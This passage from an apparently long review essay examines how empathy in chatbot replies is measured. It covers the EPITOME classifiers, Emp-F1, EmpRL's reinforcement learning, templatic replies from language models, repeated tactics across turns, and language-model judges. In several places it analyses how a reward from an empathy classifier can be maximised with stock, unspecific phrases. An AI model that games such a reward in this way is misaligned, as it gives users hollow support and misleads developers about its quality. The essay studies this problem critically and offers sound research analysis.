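Suppose a human answered the message about the flat with the specific reply, which has no emotional reaction, a strong interpretation and a strong exploration. The stock reply ("I'm so sorry to hear that. That must be terrible. What happened?") might get probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.3 for those levels, which multiply to a reward of about 0.01. A reply with 0.9 for each would get 0.73. If training rewarded more empathy instead, the same stock reply would score 5 out of 6.

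But "That must be terrible. Are you feeling alone right now?" also has the right levels, so it could score 0.73 without mentioning the flat or the dog.

### The same systems scored both ways

Ma and colleagues compare systems using a measure they call Emp-F1. The classifiers label each system's replies and the human replies, and the labels on the human replies count as correct. For each of the three mechanisms, Emp-F1 averages the F1 scores for "none", "weak" and "strong", giving more weight to the more common levels. It then takes the mean across the mechanisms.

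Three raters also scored replies to 100 messages for empathy, relevance and fluency, each on a scale of 1 to 5. MoEL, CEM and CASE are older systems built for empathetic dialogue. Llama3 is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues, and ChatGPT is GPT-3.5 Turbo with two example conversations in its prompt.

| System | Emp-F1 | Human rating, empathy | Human rating, relevance |
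|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 59.31 | 2.11 | 2.32 |
| CEM | 63.32 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| CASE | 64.72 | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| ChatGPT | 64.79 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Llama3 | 67.74 | 3.20 | 3.47 |
| EmpRL | 69.43 | 3.73 | 3.79 |

CASE and ChatGPT have nearly the same Emp-F1, but human raters rated their empathy almost two points apart on a five-point scale. The five systems other than ChatGPT rank in the same order on both measures. The correlation between Emp-F1 and the empathy rating is 0.65 across all six systems and 0.90 without ChatGPT.

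Six systems are too few to draw firm conclusions from either figure. The systems also rank in the same order on the relevance ratings as on the empathy ratings, so the raters may have been responding to general quality. Almost any sensible measure would correlate with general quality here, because older systems do worse on nearly everything.

Emp-F1 measures resemblance to the crowdworkers who played the listener, which helps explain ChatGPT's position. In one of the paper's examples, someone complains that a neighbour with an aggressive dog blocked the way out before work. The human listener replies, "Maybe you should start a petition in the neighborhood to kick her out." Under the EPITOME rules, pure advice scores 0 on all three mechanisms, so any sympathy in a system's reply would count as an error. ChatGPT is also the only one of the six systems that did not train on these conversations,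 so it had less chance to pick up the listeners' habits.

The Emp-F1 scale is also narrower than it looks. If the human replies had the same mix of empathy levels as the Reddit data, a program that never showed empathy would score about 56, only three points below MoEL.

The comparison is a good reason not to use Emp-F1 in place of human ratings, but it doesn't show how well the ordinary EPITOME total would have matched them, because Ma and colleagues don't report that total for any system.

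EmpRL's reward comes from the same classifiers used to compute Emp-F1, so its first place on that measure is unsurprising. Reinforcement learning raised its Emp-F1 from 65.70 to 69.43, but human raters never saw replies from the model as it was before this training, so we don't know whether people would have noticed any improvement.

The raters were three graduate students from the researchers' own team. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.24 and 0.31 for every system. This understates how close their ratings were, because the usual form of this kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same full disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Averaging over 100 messages also removes much of the noise. The 95% confidence interval for EmpRL's empathy rating is only ±0.10, so a gap of nearly two points is unlikely to be due to chance. When the raters compared pairs of replies, they preferred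 ChatGPT's to EmpRL's in 44% of cases and EmpRL's in 10%, with ties in the rest, so they did not simply favour their own team's system.

The evidence for EmpRL's advantage over Llama3 is weaker. EmpRL won 42 of the 100 comparisons and lost 35. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant by a sign test, but a sign test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.5.

### More varied replies after training

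EmpRL is also the best evidence that reinforcement learning with an empathy classifier does not have to narrow a system's language. Ma and colleagues trained versions that each left out one part of the reward. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 are given here as percentages.

| Version | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Emp-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.95 | 4.01 | 25.24 | 65.70 |
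| KL penalty only, no empathy reward | 12.10 | 3.96 | 25.13 | 65.90 |
| Full EmpRL | 12.90 | 4.65 | 29.03 | 69.43 |
| Empathy reward only, no KL penalty | 14.49 | 4.79 | 29.88 | 68.87 |

Distinct-2 rose by 15% with the full reward and did not change without the empathy term, so the empathy reward seems to have caused the increase. The KL penalty did not cause it, since diversity was slightly higher without the penalty. On the second dataset, from Reddit, distinct-2 rose from 25.51 to 28.43.

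The opposite happened to PARTNER, whose distinct-2 fell by 10% when it was rewarded for higher empathy. The target probably matters, because human listeners sometimes sympathise, sometimes ask questions and sometimes just give advice, and a model that has to match them can't do well by giving everyone the same reply. But PARTNER edits existing replies and EmpRL writes its own, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

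Distinct-2 also doesn't count stock phrases. Ma and colleagues don't report reply lengths, and shorter replies tend to raise the figure. EmpRL's sample replies mix stock phrases with more specific responses. When someone mentions that the toy shop chain Toys-R-Us has closed, it answers, "Ouch! You must be really sorry", and then asks about other places to take the children. The question suits a toy shop, although the speaker never mentioned children. It replies to the person with the difficult neighbour, "I see. I know what you mean. We all have trouble with our neighbors."

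### Ratings from the other person in the conversation

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) compared classifier scores with ratings from the people who received the replies, since outside raters can only imagine how a reply would feel. Crowdworkers read a news article, discussed it by text with another crowdworker or a GPT-based chatbot, and then rated from 1 to 7 whether their partner "had genuine empathy". The data cover 59 conversations between people and 96 with a chatbot. The researchers scored each partner's messages with three classifiers based on EPITOME, combined the scores for each conversation and correlated them with the ratings.

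| Classifier | Correlation, human partners | Correlation, chatbots | Correlation, all partners | Mean score, humans | Mean score, chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Interpretations | 0.16 | −0.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Explorations | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.11 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

For emotional reactions, the correlation is weakly positive among human partners and among chatbots. It disappears when the two groups are combined because the classifier scored chatbots higher than people, while participants rated chatbots much lower on empathy (4.04 on average, against 5.42 for people). A developer who used this score to compare the two groups would have ranked them in the wrong order.

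Interpretation scores correlate positively with ratings overall because human partners had higher scores and higher ratings than chatbots. Among chatbots alone, those with higher interpretation scores tended to get slightly lower ratings. The chatbot-only comparison is more relevant to training, because training uses the reward to compare replies from the same kind of system.

These correlations are all small. With the largest, 0.25, the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. With 96 conversations, a correlation must exceed about 0.20 in size to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the chatbot correlations does. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that interpretations or questions put people off. The safer conclusion is that none of the three scores was a good guide to how empathetic a chatbot seemed.

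Classifier error may not explain all of the disagreement. A label on each message showed participants when they were talking to a bot, and some may refuse on principle to credit a bot with "genuine" empathy, which would lower the chatbots' ratings whatever they wrote. The classifiers were also trained on mental-health forums, where conversations differ from a chat about a news article.

None of the methods tested predicted the ratings well. Liu and colleagues trained another model directly on people's ratings of their partners' empathy in similar conversations, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the new ratings. GPT-4o, which read the whole conversation, reached 0.07.

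*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a chatbot that coached people to exercise more. Each participant talked to three versions of the chatbot, designed to express different amounts of empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 237 conversations using the EPITOME definitions and examples, and gave the least empathetic version significantly lower scores on all three mechanisms.

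Participants' average empathy ratings for the three versions were 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96, with no significant differences. Some participants rated the version designed to lack empathy as the most empathetic. In interviews, one said they "did not really care about it being empathetic". Most people who answered the recruitment survey had leaned towards a direct coach over an empathetic one.

Scores for emotional reactions correlated with how useful participants found the advice (0.25), their intention to follow it (0.16) and their confidence that they could (0.14). Interpretation scores correlated only with usefulness (0.14). The paper concludes that empathy can help people who don't notice it. That is possible, but the chatbot might have replied more warmly in conversations that were going well for other reasons. Many of the conversations came from the same people, so the correlations are less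 certain than they would be with 237 separate participants. The scores also came from a large language model, which may apply the definitions quite differently from the trained classifier.

### Which human rating should a classifier match?

Human ratings often disagree with one another, which might make a classifier's low agreement with one group of people matter more. *CUEMPATHY* (2024) presents a collection of counselling sessions with empathy ratings from observers and clients. In a preliminary analysis, the observers' ratings did not correlate with the clients', even when both used the same scale. The clients' ratings on two different scales did correlate with each other, which suggests that clients had a consistent view of their therapist that the observers didn't share.

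This weakens the argument that expressed empathy can stand in for perceived empathy. In these sessions, even a classifier that perfectly reproduced the observers' ratings would have given almost no information about the clients' own ratings. But spoken counselling differs from short written replies, and Sharma and colleagues' annotators followed rules written for text.

Noise in the ratings also limits how high a correlation can be. The ratings' reliability is the share of their variation that would recur if the same people rated again, and the highest possible correlation is the square root of that share. If the share were 0.3, even a perfect classifier could reach a correlation of only about 0.55, and a correlation of 0.25 would be almost half of the maximum. Liu and colleagues had one rating per partner, so nobody can calculate the limit for their data.

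Human ratings can be too noisy for any classifier to agree with them well. Jisun's volunteers did little better than chance at picking the warmer of two replies. When they compared steered and unsteered answers by choosing among three options, pairs of volunteers chose the same option only 28% of the time.

Agreement also depends on what people are asked to rate. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024) compares four perceived qualities of a conversation with overall satisfaction. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.58 with helpfulness, 0.41 with engagement and 0.40 with understanding, but only 0.10 with sympathy, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A classifier could therefore rate accurately how sympathetic a reply sounds and still predict satisfaction poorly. Affective empathy may also be easier to score than perspective-taking. In *Talk, Listen, Connect*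 (2024), GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings for emotional response and 0.02 for perspective-taking.

### What ratings of single replies miss

Even reliable human raters can overlook formulaic sympathy if they see only one reply at a time. Lee and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 survey with an imaginary program that answers "I'm happy to hear that" if a message sounds positive and "I'm sorry to hear that" otherwise.

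Suppose a program gives everybody the same kind reply. One rater sees it as a response to "My cat is sick", and another sees it as a response to someone who has lost a job. Both might give it good marks because it is fluent and relevant, and neither can know that the program says the same thing to everybody. Comparing two systems one reply at a time has the same weakness. Of the 21 systems in the survey, 19 had some form of human evaluation, and most of these evaluations used ratings or comparisons of this kind.

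Lee and colleagues expect the program's replies to always be judged empathetic, which is probably too strong. Nobody seems to have tested the program's replies on raters. Ma and colleagues' raters gave low marks to CEM, which repeated whole replies more than any other system Lee and colleagues tested. But systems of that generation also make mistakes that the two-reply program would avoid. When someone mentioned a phone call from a long-lost friend, CASE answered, "Oh wow, that is a lot of money!" CEM's low marks may reflect errors like this rather than its repetition.

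A rater who reads 100 replies from one system may not notice repetition. If CEM used its 795 replies equally often, a random sample of 100 would contain about 94 different ones. In practice, some replies are more common than others, so there would be more repeats, but repetition would still be far easier to notice in the two-reply program. Blind rating stops raters from favouring a system, but it also makes a system's repetition harder to detect. When replies from six systems are mixed together without names, a rater who sees "I am sorry to hear that" for the fifth time can't tell whether one system or several wrote it.

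In a separate check for repetition, Ma and colleagues read the replies from the human evaluation and found that 47% of ChatGPT's followed the same pattern of restating the emotion and then adding information. ChatGPT still had the highest human ratings for empathy, relevance and fluency. None of those criteria measures whether the system answers other people in the same way.

A better test would show each rater several replies from one system, with the messages they answer, and ask whether the replies could be swapped without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues also recommend evaluating several turns of a conversation. The two methods would reveal different problems, since a system can vary its wording within each conversation and still start every conversation with the same sentence.

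## Do people mind formulaic sympathy?

A very formulaic system can still earn good ratings from people who see one reply at a time. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues found that readers rated replies by three language models as more empathic than replies by people, although most of the models' replies fitted a single template. But that template differs from stock sympathy such as "I'm so sorry to hear that. That must be terrible. What happened?", so the ratings are weak evidence that people like such phrases.

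### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues describe a reply by its tactics, meaning what each part does for the person addressed. They drew their first list of tactics from psychological research on empathy and social support, then revised it while reading replies. The template contains the seven tactics marked with a letter in the table below.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
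| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal | R | "That was out of your control" |
| Self-disclosure | none | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | none | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
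| Questioning | none | "How are you feeling?" |

In the first of two studies, 27 freelance writers with a background in psychology wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts about problems such as relationships, work and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts. Three annotators labelled the tactic in each phrase of the same 100 replies and agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them labelled the rest.

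Another 500 people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, while the models' replies averaged 4.14 (Llama), 4.18 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 4.20 (Qwen). Length doesn't explain Llama's higher score, since its replies averaged 147 words and the human ones 234.

This fits earlier research. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI-written replies and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. They also cite experiments in which people found a reply less empathic if the researchers told them an AI had written it. The ratings therefore describe how the text reads to a stranger who doesn't know its origin, and the people who wrote the Reddit posts didn't rate the replies.

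The second study compared replies by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 with the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each of 1,000 other posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the tactics, and its labels matched the human labels from the first study with an average F1 of 0.70. The empathy ratings cover only the first study.

### How the template works

Each reply becomes a string of letters, one for each tactic, and several phrases in a row with the same tactic count once. Gueorguieva and colleagues then search the strings with a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern in text. The opening of their template is

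X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark means that the item before it may occur once or not at all. Square brackets stand for any one of the letters inside them, and a plus sign allows one or more of those letters in any order. In words, a matching reply goes through these stages:

1. It may begin with an emotional expression.
2. It paraphrases what the person said, validates their feelings, or does both.
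3. It may add another emotional expression or some encouragement.
4. It gives advice or information, or paraphrases again.

The full template adds [VXER]+ [AIP]+ twice, so the reply keeps moving between reassurance and practical help.

For example, a reply to the person who has to leave their flat might be "I'm so sorry. You have six weeks to find a place that takes dogs, and anyone would be worried. You could write to small landlords directly, because some make exceptions." Its string, XPVAI, matches the opening.

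The next table shows how many replies match. The full-template figures also include shorter replies that end exactly where an earlier stage of the template ends. The last column gives the average share of a matching reply's tactics that the template covers.

| Writer | Match the opening | Match the full template | Proportion covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a psychology background | 61% | 40% | 82% |
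| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template from the first study's replies, so the second study, which used newer models, is a better test of it. The template still fits most of the newer models' replies and very few of the Reddit comments.

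However, the template is looser than its name suggests. A reply that only alternated between validating and paraphrasing, three times each, would match all of it. Two matching replies can differ completely in wording and content, and the researchers stress that the models often refer back to what the person said.

The comparison is also between single models and groups of people. Llama 3.3 wrote 1,000 replies, while the Reddit comments came from many people with different habits. One person who answered 1,000 posts might look formulaic too.

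Another difference is self-disclosure, which the template has no place for. It appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments and in none of the models' replies in the first study. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if every matching comment came from the 32% without self-disclosure, only about a fifth of those would match, far below the figures for the models.

The people with a psychology background matched the template much more often than the Reddit commenters did. They may have learned to reply this way in training, or they may have been following the instruction to give their best empathic reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues also can't rule out that some of them used AI.

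It is unclear whether readers liked the models' replies because of the template. The paper suggests this explanation but doesn't compare the ratings of replies that matched the template with those that didn't. The human replies in the first study would allow this comparison, since 40% of them matched. Readers may have rated the models' replies higher for other reasons, such as clearer writing or more accurate paraphrasing.

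### A different formula from the one classifiers reward

The stock reply about the flat doesn't match even the opening of the template. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is an emotional expression (X) and "That must be terrible" is probably validation (V), but the template then requires advice, information or paraphrasing, and "What happened?" is a question.

The EPITOME scale also ranks the two kinds of reply differently from what the human ratings might suggest. Scored by hand, the XPVAI reply gets about 4 out of 6: 2 for "I'm so sorry", 2 for recognising the worry, and nothing for the advice. The stock reply gets 5 because it asks a question. Training a system to raise the EPITOME total would therefore reward asking questions but not giving advice.

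The models in the first study gave advice in 89 to 99% of their replies, but Llama asked questions in only 11%, GPT-4 Turbo in 6% and Qwen in 1%. The set-up may have discouraged questions, since each model wrote a single reply and nobody could respond to it. Even so, readers gave high ratings to replies that mostly lacked one of the three mechanisms EPITOME counts.

In the models' replies, "I'm so sorry to hear that" is often the start of a longer sentence. In the paper's annotated example, GPT-4 Turbo answers someone whose anger at a video game has led to self-harm. Its first sentence begins "I'm really sorry to hear that" and goes on to describe the rage and frustration. The annotators split this sentence into an emotional expression and a paraphrase. Readers who rated such a reply highly may have valued the sympathy phrase, the paraphrase, or the six numbered suggestions that came later.

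### Repetition within a conversation

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the models' predictable rhythm to become noticeable after several interactions, but they only studied single replies. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studies whole conversations using the same ten tactics. Its measure, tactic stickiness, is the probability that a tactic the supporter uses in one turn appears again in their next turn. If a chatbot gives advice in ten turns, and six of those are followed by another turn with advice, the stickiness of advice is 0.6.

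The researchers took 322 emotional-support conversations between people and chatbots from two existing collections, WildChat and SENSE-7, and compared them with 50 in which the supporter was human. They labelled every sentence using ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned to recognise one tactic.

| Supporter | Pairs of consecutive turns | Overlap in two-word sequences | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | Stickiness |
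|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

The models repeated tactics about twice as often as people did, but similarity of meaning, measured by BERTScore, hardly differed between them. The models tended to repeat the tactics they used most. They gave advice in 64 to 89% of their turns but asked questions in only 25 to 34%, whereas people asked questions in 42% of theirs.

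Part of the difference in stickiness comes from turn length. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used about two tactics per turn. If they had picked two of the ten tactics at random each time, a tactic would have recurred 20% of the time. Zhan and colleagues don't report the number of tactics for the three models in the table, but a plain Qwen3 model they tested separately used 4.5 tactics in 70 words. Random choice would give that model a stickiness of at least 0.45, and its measured value was 0.51.

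Length probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhan and colleagues also compared how often a tactic appeared after a turn that contained it and after a turn that didn't. The difference was small for people and large for the models. Some of that gap could come from the users, since someone who keeps asking for practical help will keep getting advice.

Low stickiness also doesn't guarantee good support. On a scale from 1 to 5 for overall empathy, a language model judge rated the human turns 2.90 and the plain Qwen3 model's turns 3.60. Human supporters can also be repetitive. In one conversation printed in the paper, the supporter's first five turns to a person who feels detached after a promotion all include a question, and three of them contain nothing else.

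### Does repetition put people off?

After 69 of the SENSE-7 conversations, users rated their experience with the chatbot from 1 to 5. Zhan and colleagues correlated these ratings with each conversation's average stickiness.

| Statement | Correlation with stickiness (ρ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| I was successful in completing the task | −0.155 | 0.204 |
| I was engaged in the conversation | −0.177 | 0.146 |
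| I had a positive interaction with the AI | −0.172 | 0.157 |
| I would use this AI agent again | −0.287 | 0.017 |

People whose chatbot repeated its tactics more were less willing to use it again. This is the most direct evidence so far that repetition matters to users, and Zhan and colleagues use it as part of their case for training a model to vary its tactics. But the evidence is quite weak. With 69 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.49 to −0.05. Of the four correlations tested, it is the only one that differs clearly from zero, and a standard correction for four tests would raise its p-value to about 0.07.

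All four correlations point in the direction we would expect if people dislike repetition. They would also point that way if one group of unhappy users affected all four ratings, because people who find a chatbot useless tend to rate it low on everything. These users may also repeat a request that the chatbot failed to meet and get the same kind of answer again. We can't distinguish this from an effect of the repetition itself using the correlations alone.

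Stickiness also doesn't count stock phrases. A chatbot that asks a different, well-chosen question in every turn has high stickiness for questioning. Stickiness could be low for a chatbot that opens every conversation with "I'm so sorry to hear that" but never repeats it within one. To find out whether people tire of the phrase, researchers would have to follow the same users over many conversations and count how often they see it.

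### Stock phrases as courtesy

A stock phrase may be harmless, or even useful, if a specific reply follows it. People say "I'm sorry to hear that" partly to acknowledge bad news before they respond to its content, and they don't expect it to be original, just as they don't expect that of "good morning" or "congratulations". A system that leaves the phrase out might therefore seem abrupt, even if it understands the problem well.

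Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grafting Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Emotion Elicitation in Dialog Generation* that generic replies like "I'm sorry to hear that" can also soothe people. They divide a good reply into a generic part and a part specific to the context. To find suitable generic replies for their system, they used HEAL, a database that groups 47,109 descriptions of distress into 4,363 clusters and links them to common replies and the reactions that followed. They kept the replies that had drawn positive reactions, such as thanks.

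Gratitude is some evidence that people welcome generic sympathy. But people also give thanks out of politeness, and the database doesn't show how the same people would have reacted to a more specific reply. Zhu and colleagues also set a low standard for the specific part of the reply. Their example, to a user who talks about the hardest time of her life, is "I can't imagine what you must have gone through". This would suit almost any serious misfortune, so the whole reply consists of stock phrases.

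Interviews with people who play patients in medical training support a limited version of the argument. For *Medical communication*, Laughey, Grandal and Finn (2018) interviewed 18 of these simulated patients at two British medical schools. The simulated patients recommended responding to a patient's cues with short statements of empathy, such as "oh, that must be really difficult for you". But they also said they could easily tell whether a student was sincere or had merely remembered that a statement was due. One described a student whose statements didn't seem genuine because her face didn't match her words.

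The same sentence can therefore please or annoy, depending on how and when someone says it. A written reply has no facial expression or tone of voice, which removes some signs of insincerity and some ways to show sincerity. The reader can judge only the words and how well they fit the message, so the sentences around a stock phrase may matter more in a chat than in a consulting room.

No one seems to have run a controlled test of whether people mind formulaic sympathy. Researchers could give people who have described a real problem one of three replies: a specific reply, the same reply with "I'm so sorry to hear that" in front, or the stock phrase followed by a generic question. If recipients rated the first two equally and the third lower, the phrase would be harmless as an opening but a poor substitute for a specific reply. The EPITOME scale would add 2 points for the opening whether or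 not recipients cared about it.

### Sympathy said for marks

Medical students have had an incentive much like the reward from an empathy classifier. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a student typically talks to an actor playing a patient while an examiner marks the student. The marking scheme often includes empathy, and an examiner can more easily give credit for what the student says than for what the student feels.

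The essayist Leslie Jamison played patients in exams for medical students in the United States. Her checklist included whether students had voiced empathy for her situation. *Assessing institutional empathy in medical settings* (Atkins and Roberts, 2018) quotes her account of hearing "that must be really hard" about a dying baby and then about the fear of having a seizure in a grocery store. The comments came to feel "aggressive in their formulaic insistence" to her. She heard the same words from many students about very different problems, which a patient with one doctor would not.

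There is some evidence that exams increase the use of such phrases. According to *Simulated consultations*, a sociolinguistic study, candidates say "I understand how you feel" and "I'm sorry to hear about that" more often than doctors do in real practice, and often at different points in the conversation. This would fit with people adapting to a measure that rewards wording, but exams also differ from practice in other ways, and textbooks recommend the phrases too. A widely used guide quoted by Atkins and Roberts advises students to work out exact phrases for showing empathy.

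In *‘I’m sorry to hear that’*, Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020) interviewed 19 students training as physician associates, healthcare professionals who work alongside doctors. Some said they used statements of empathy in exams to tick a box. One had received negative feedback in a practice exam for showing no empathy where the student wouldn't have shown any in real life. A family doctor had corrected another for leaving out "I feel sorry for you", which the student thought sounded robotic.

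The researchers call the resulting discomfort "empathic dissonance". The students felt they had to say something they didn't mean, and worried that patients would notice. They also saw doctors use such phrases to avoid emotional involvement, saying how sorry they were and moving straight to the next question. Laughey, Brown and Finn think the phrases can work when the speaker means them, but that teaching and exams rely on them too much.

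Medical students gave similar accounts in *Empathy in Medical Education* (Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 13 senior students and 9 tutors. The students said a rote statement was enough to earn the marks, whether or not they meant it. One tutor advised students to find words that felt right to them and not to rely on stock phrases.

A more specific phrase can still feel scripted. In *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a first-year medical student describes having to use the format "you feel sad, because" and then fill in what had happened. This names both the feeling and its cause, so it would count as specific, but the student found it "clunky". The language models' paraphrases have a similar structure, although readers of single replies don't seem to mind them.

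These interviews mostly record what students dislike saying, which may differ from what patients dislike hearing. A language model's training doesn't depend on whether the model is comfortable with a phrase. The evidence from listeners comes from people who play patients, not from people who are ill. The interview studies are small and mostly British. They show that some listeners and speakers object to rote sympathy, but not how common the objection is.

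Examiners' reactions are especially relevant to reward design because examiners set the score. Atkins and Roberts studied recordings from a British licensing exam for health professionals. Examiners who watched clips often criticised some candidates for sounding formulaic and insincere. Yet successful candidates used empathy phrases more often than unsuccessful ones. The difference was in their phrasing and delivery. Successful candidates added small conversational touches to the standard sentences, as in "Do you know what – I really do understand that".

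This sentence contains no more information about the patient than "I understand how you feel". The examiners may have responded to a more natural form of the same phrase, although they also heard the candidate's intonation and the rest of the consultation. Atkins and Roberts warn that such judgements can disadvantage candidates who trained abroad, because differences in intonation can make sincere words sound insincere. Training a dialogue system on such judgements risks producing stock phrases that are harder to recognise, without making the replies more specific.

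## Do newer judges and reward models fall for the same phrases?

Many researchers now grade empathy with a large language model instead of a small classifier. They give the model a prompt containing the scoring rules and the conversation, and it returns a score. Shi and colleagues, for instance, have GPT-4o rate counselling replies from 1 to 5. Such a model can judge a reply against the rest of the conversation, much as an examiner can weigh a candidate's words against everything the patient has said.

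A prompt can explicitly tell the judge not to reward stock phrases. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) has the judge rate empathy from 1 to 10 and specifies that "polite acknowledgment alone does not justify 7+". A second prompt has it rate specificity and give generic replies 1 to 3. The evaluation prompt in *Echo-N1* tells the judge to deduct points for repeating the user's meaning in fancier words. These prompts show that the researchers know about the problem, but not that the judges follow the instructions.

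For training, developers often use a reward model, typically a language model adapted to produce a single score. It learns from people's choices between replies, or from reactions such as a heart under a message. Without written criteria for empathy like those EPITOME's designers set out, a reward model can learn anything that distinguishes the preferred replies, including their length or a phrase they often contain.

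### Where language models agree with experts

The most careful test of language-model judges is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections: EmpatheticDialogues, the Reddit part of EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. In Perceived Empathy, people replied to a stranger's account of a personal situation. In Lend an Ear, participants supported a simulated partner with a problem at work.

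Three communication specialists, who also co-wrote the paper, answered three to nine questions about each conversation, from a set of 21. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions after reading a description of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. The table shows some of the results as weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The non-experts are crowdworkers for Lend an Ear and, for the other collections, the annotators whose labels came with the data.

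| Question | Experts with one another | Non-experts with experts | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| EPITOME: explorations | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| EmpatheticDialogues: empathy | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Perceived Empathy: practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Lend an Ear: encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
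| Lend an Ear: demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Lend an Ear: dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 among the experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts. The experts were compared with one another, but Gemini was compared with the median of all three, which is a steadier target, so the similar figures don't make Gemini as reliable as an expert. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly to Gemini, and newer models may well do better.

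Gemini did best on questions with visible evidence in the text, such as whether the supporter asked questions or gave advice. It did worst on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. The experts classed "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everyone goes through. A judge that often misses this could give a good score to a reply that sounds sympathetic but brushes the problem aside.

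The EPITOME rows are also relevant to the older classifiers, which learned from the non-experts' labels. Those labels match the experts' well for emotional reactions but less well for interpretations and explorations. The non-experts found a strong interpretation in 50% of the sampled conversations, and the experts in only 20%. One non-expert marked a reply that included the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" as a strong exploration. All three experts called it weak, partly because it was superficial, and Gemini's ratings were in line with theirs. The labels may therefore be part of the reason the classifiers give generic questions high scores, and a language-model judge won't necessarily do the same.

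But people wrote all the replies in this study, and none of them was trying to get a high score from Gemini, so the agreement may not hold once training rewards higher scores. Scores can also be too close to the maximum to show improvement. In the comparison by Ha, Lee and colleagues, GPT-5-mini already gave Llama's replies almost full marks for interpretations, so a more specific reply could hardly have scored higher.

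A judge that matches the experts may also agree less with the people who receive the replies. Kumar and colleagues could compare outside ratings with recipients' ratings for six questions in the Perceived Empathy data. The median kappa with recipients was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. They suspect that crowdworkers and recipients both tend to rate generously, which would inflate their agreement. They don't report a kappa between Gemini and the recipients.

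The choice of questions also matters. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) uses a language model to score conversations on the six Lend an Ear questions, one of which counts unsolicited advice against the supporter. The well-liked template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found includes advice in almost every reply. A system trained on these six scores would probably drop the advice but keep the paraphrasing and validation, so it could become just as formulaic in a different way.

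### Overall empathy and its parts

Agreement is weaker when the judge has to predict how users rated a chatbot. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, used 672 conversations from SENSE-7, in which users stated beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they had perceived. GPT-4o read each conversation and estimated the user's average empathy rating. With a plain prompt, its estimates correlated at 0.28 with the real ratings. Adding a list of typical user complaints and a few similar conversations with their ratings raised the correlation to 0.37. A reward model trained on the users' ratings reached 0.43, which still leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained.

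In another experiment, GPT-4 labelled conversations as empathetic or non-empathetic, and the researchers compared its labels with users' ratings on each dimension of empathy. The labels matched the average of those ratings best. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that language models understand empathy in general but not its dimensions in detail.

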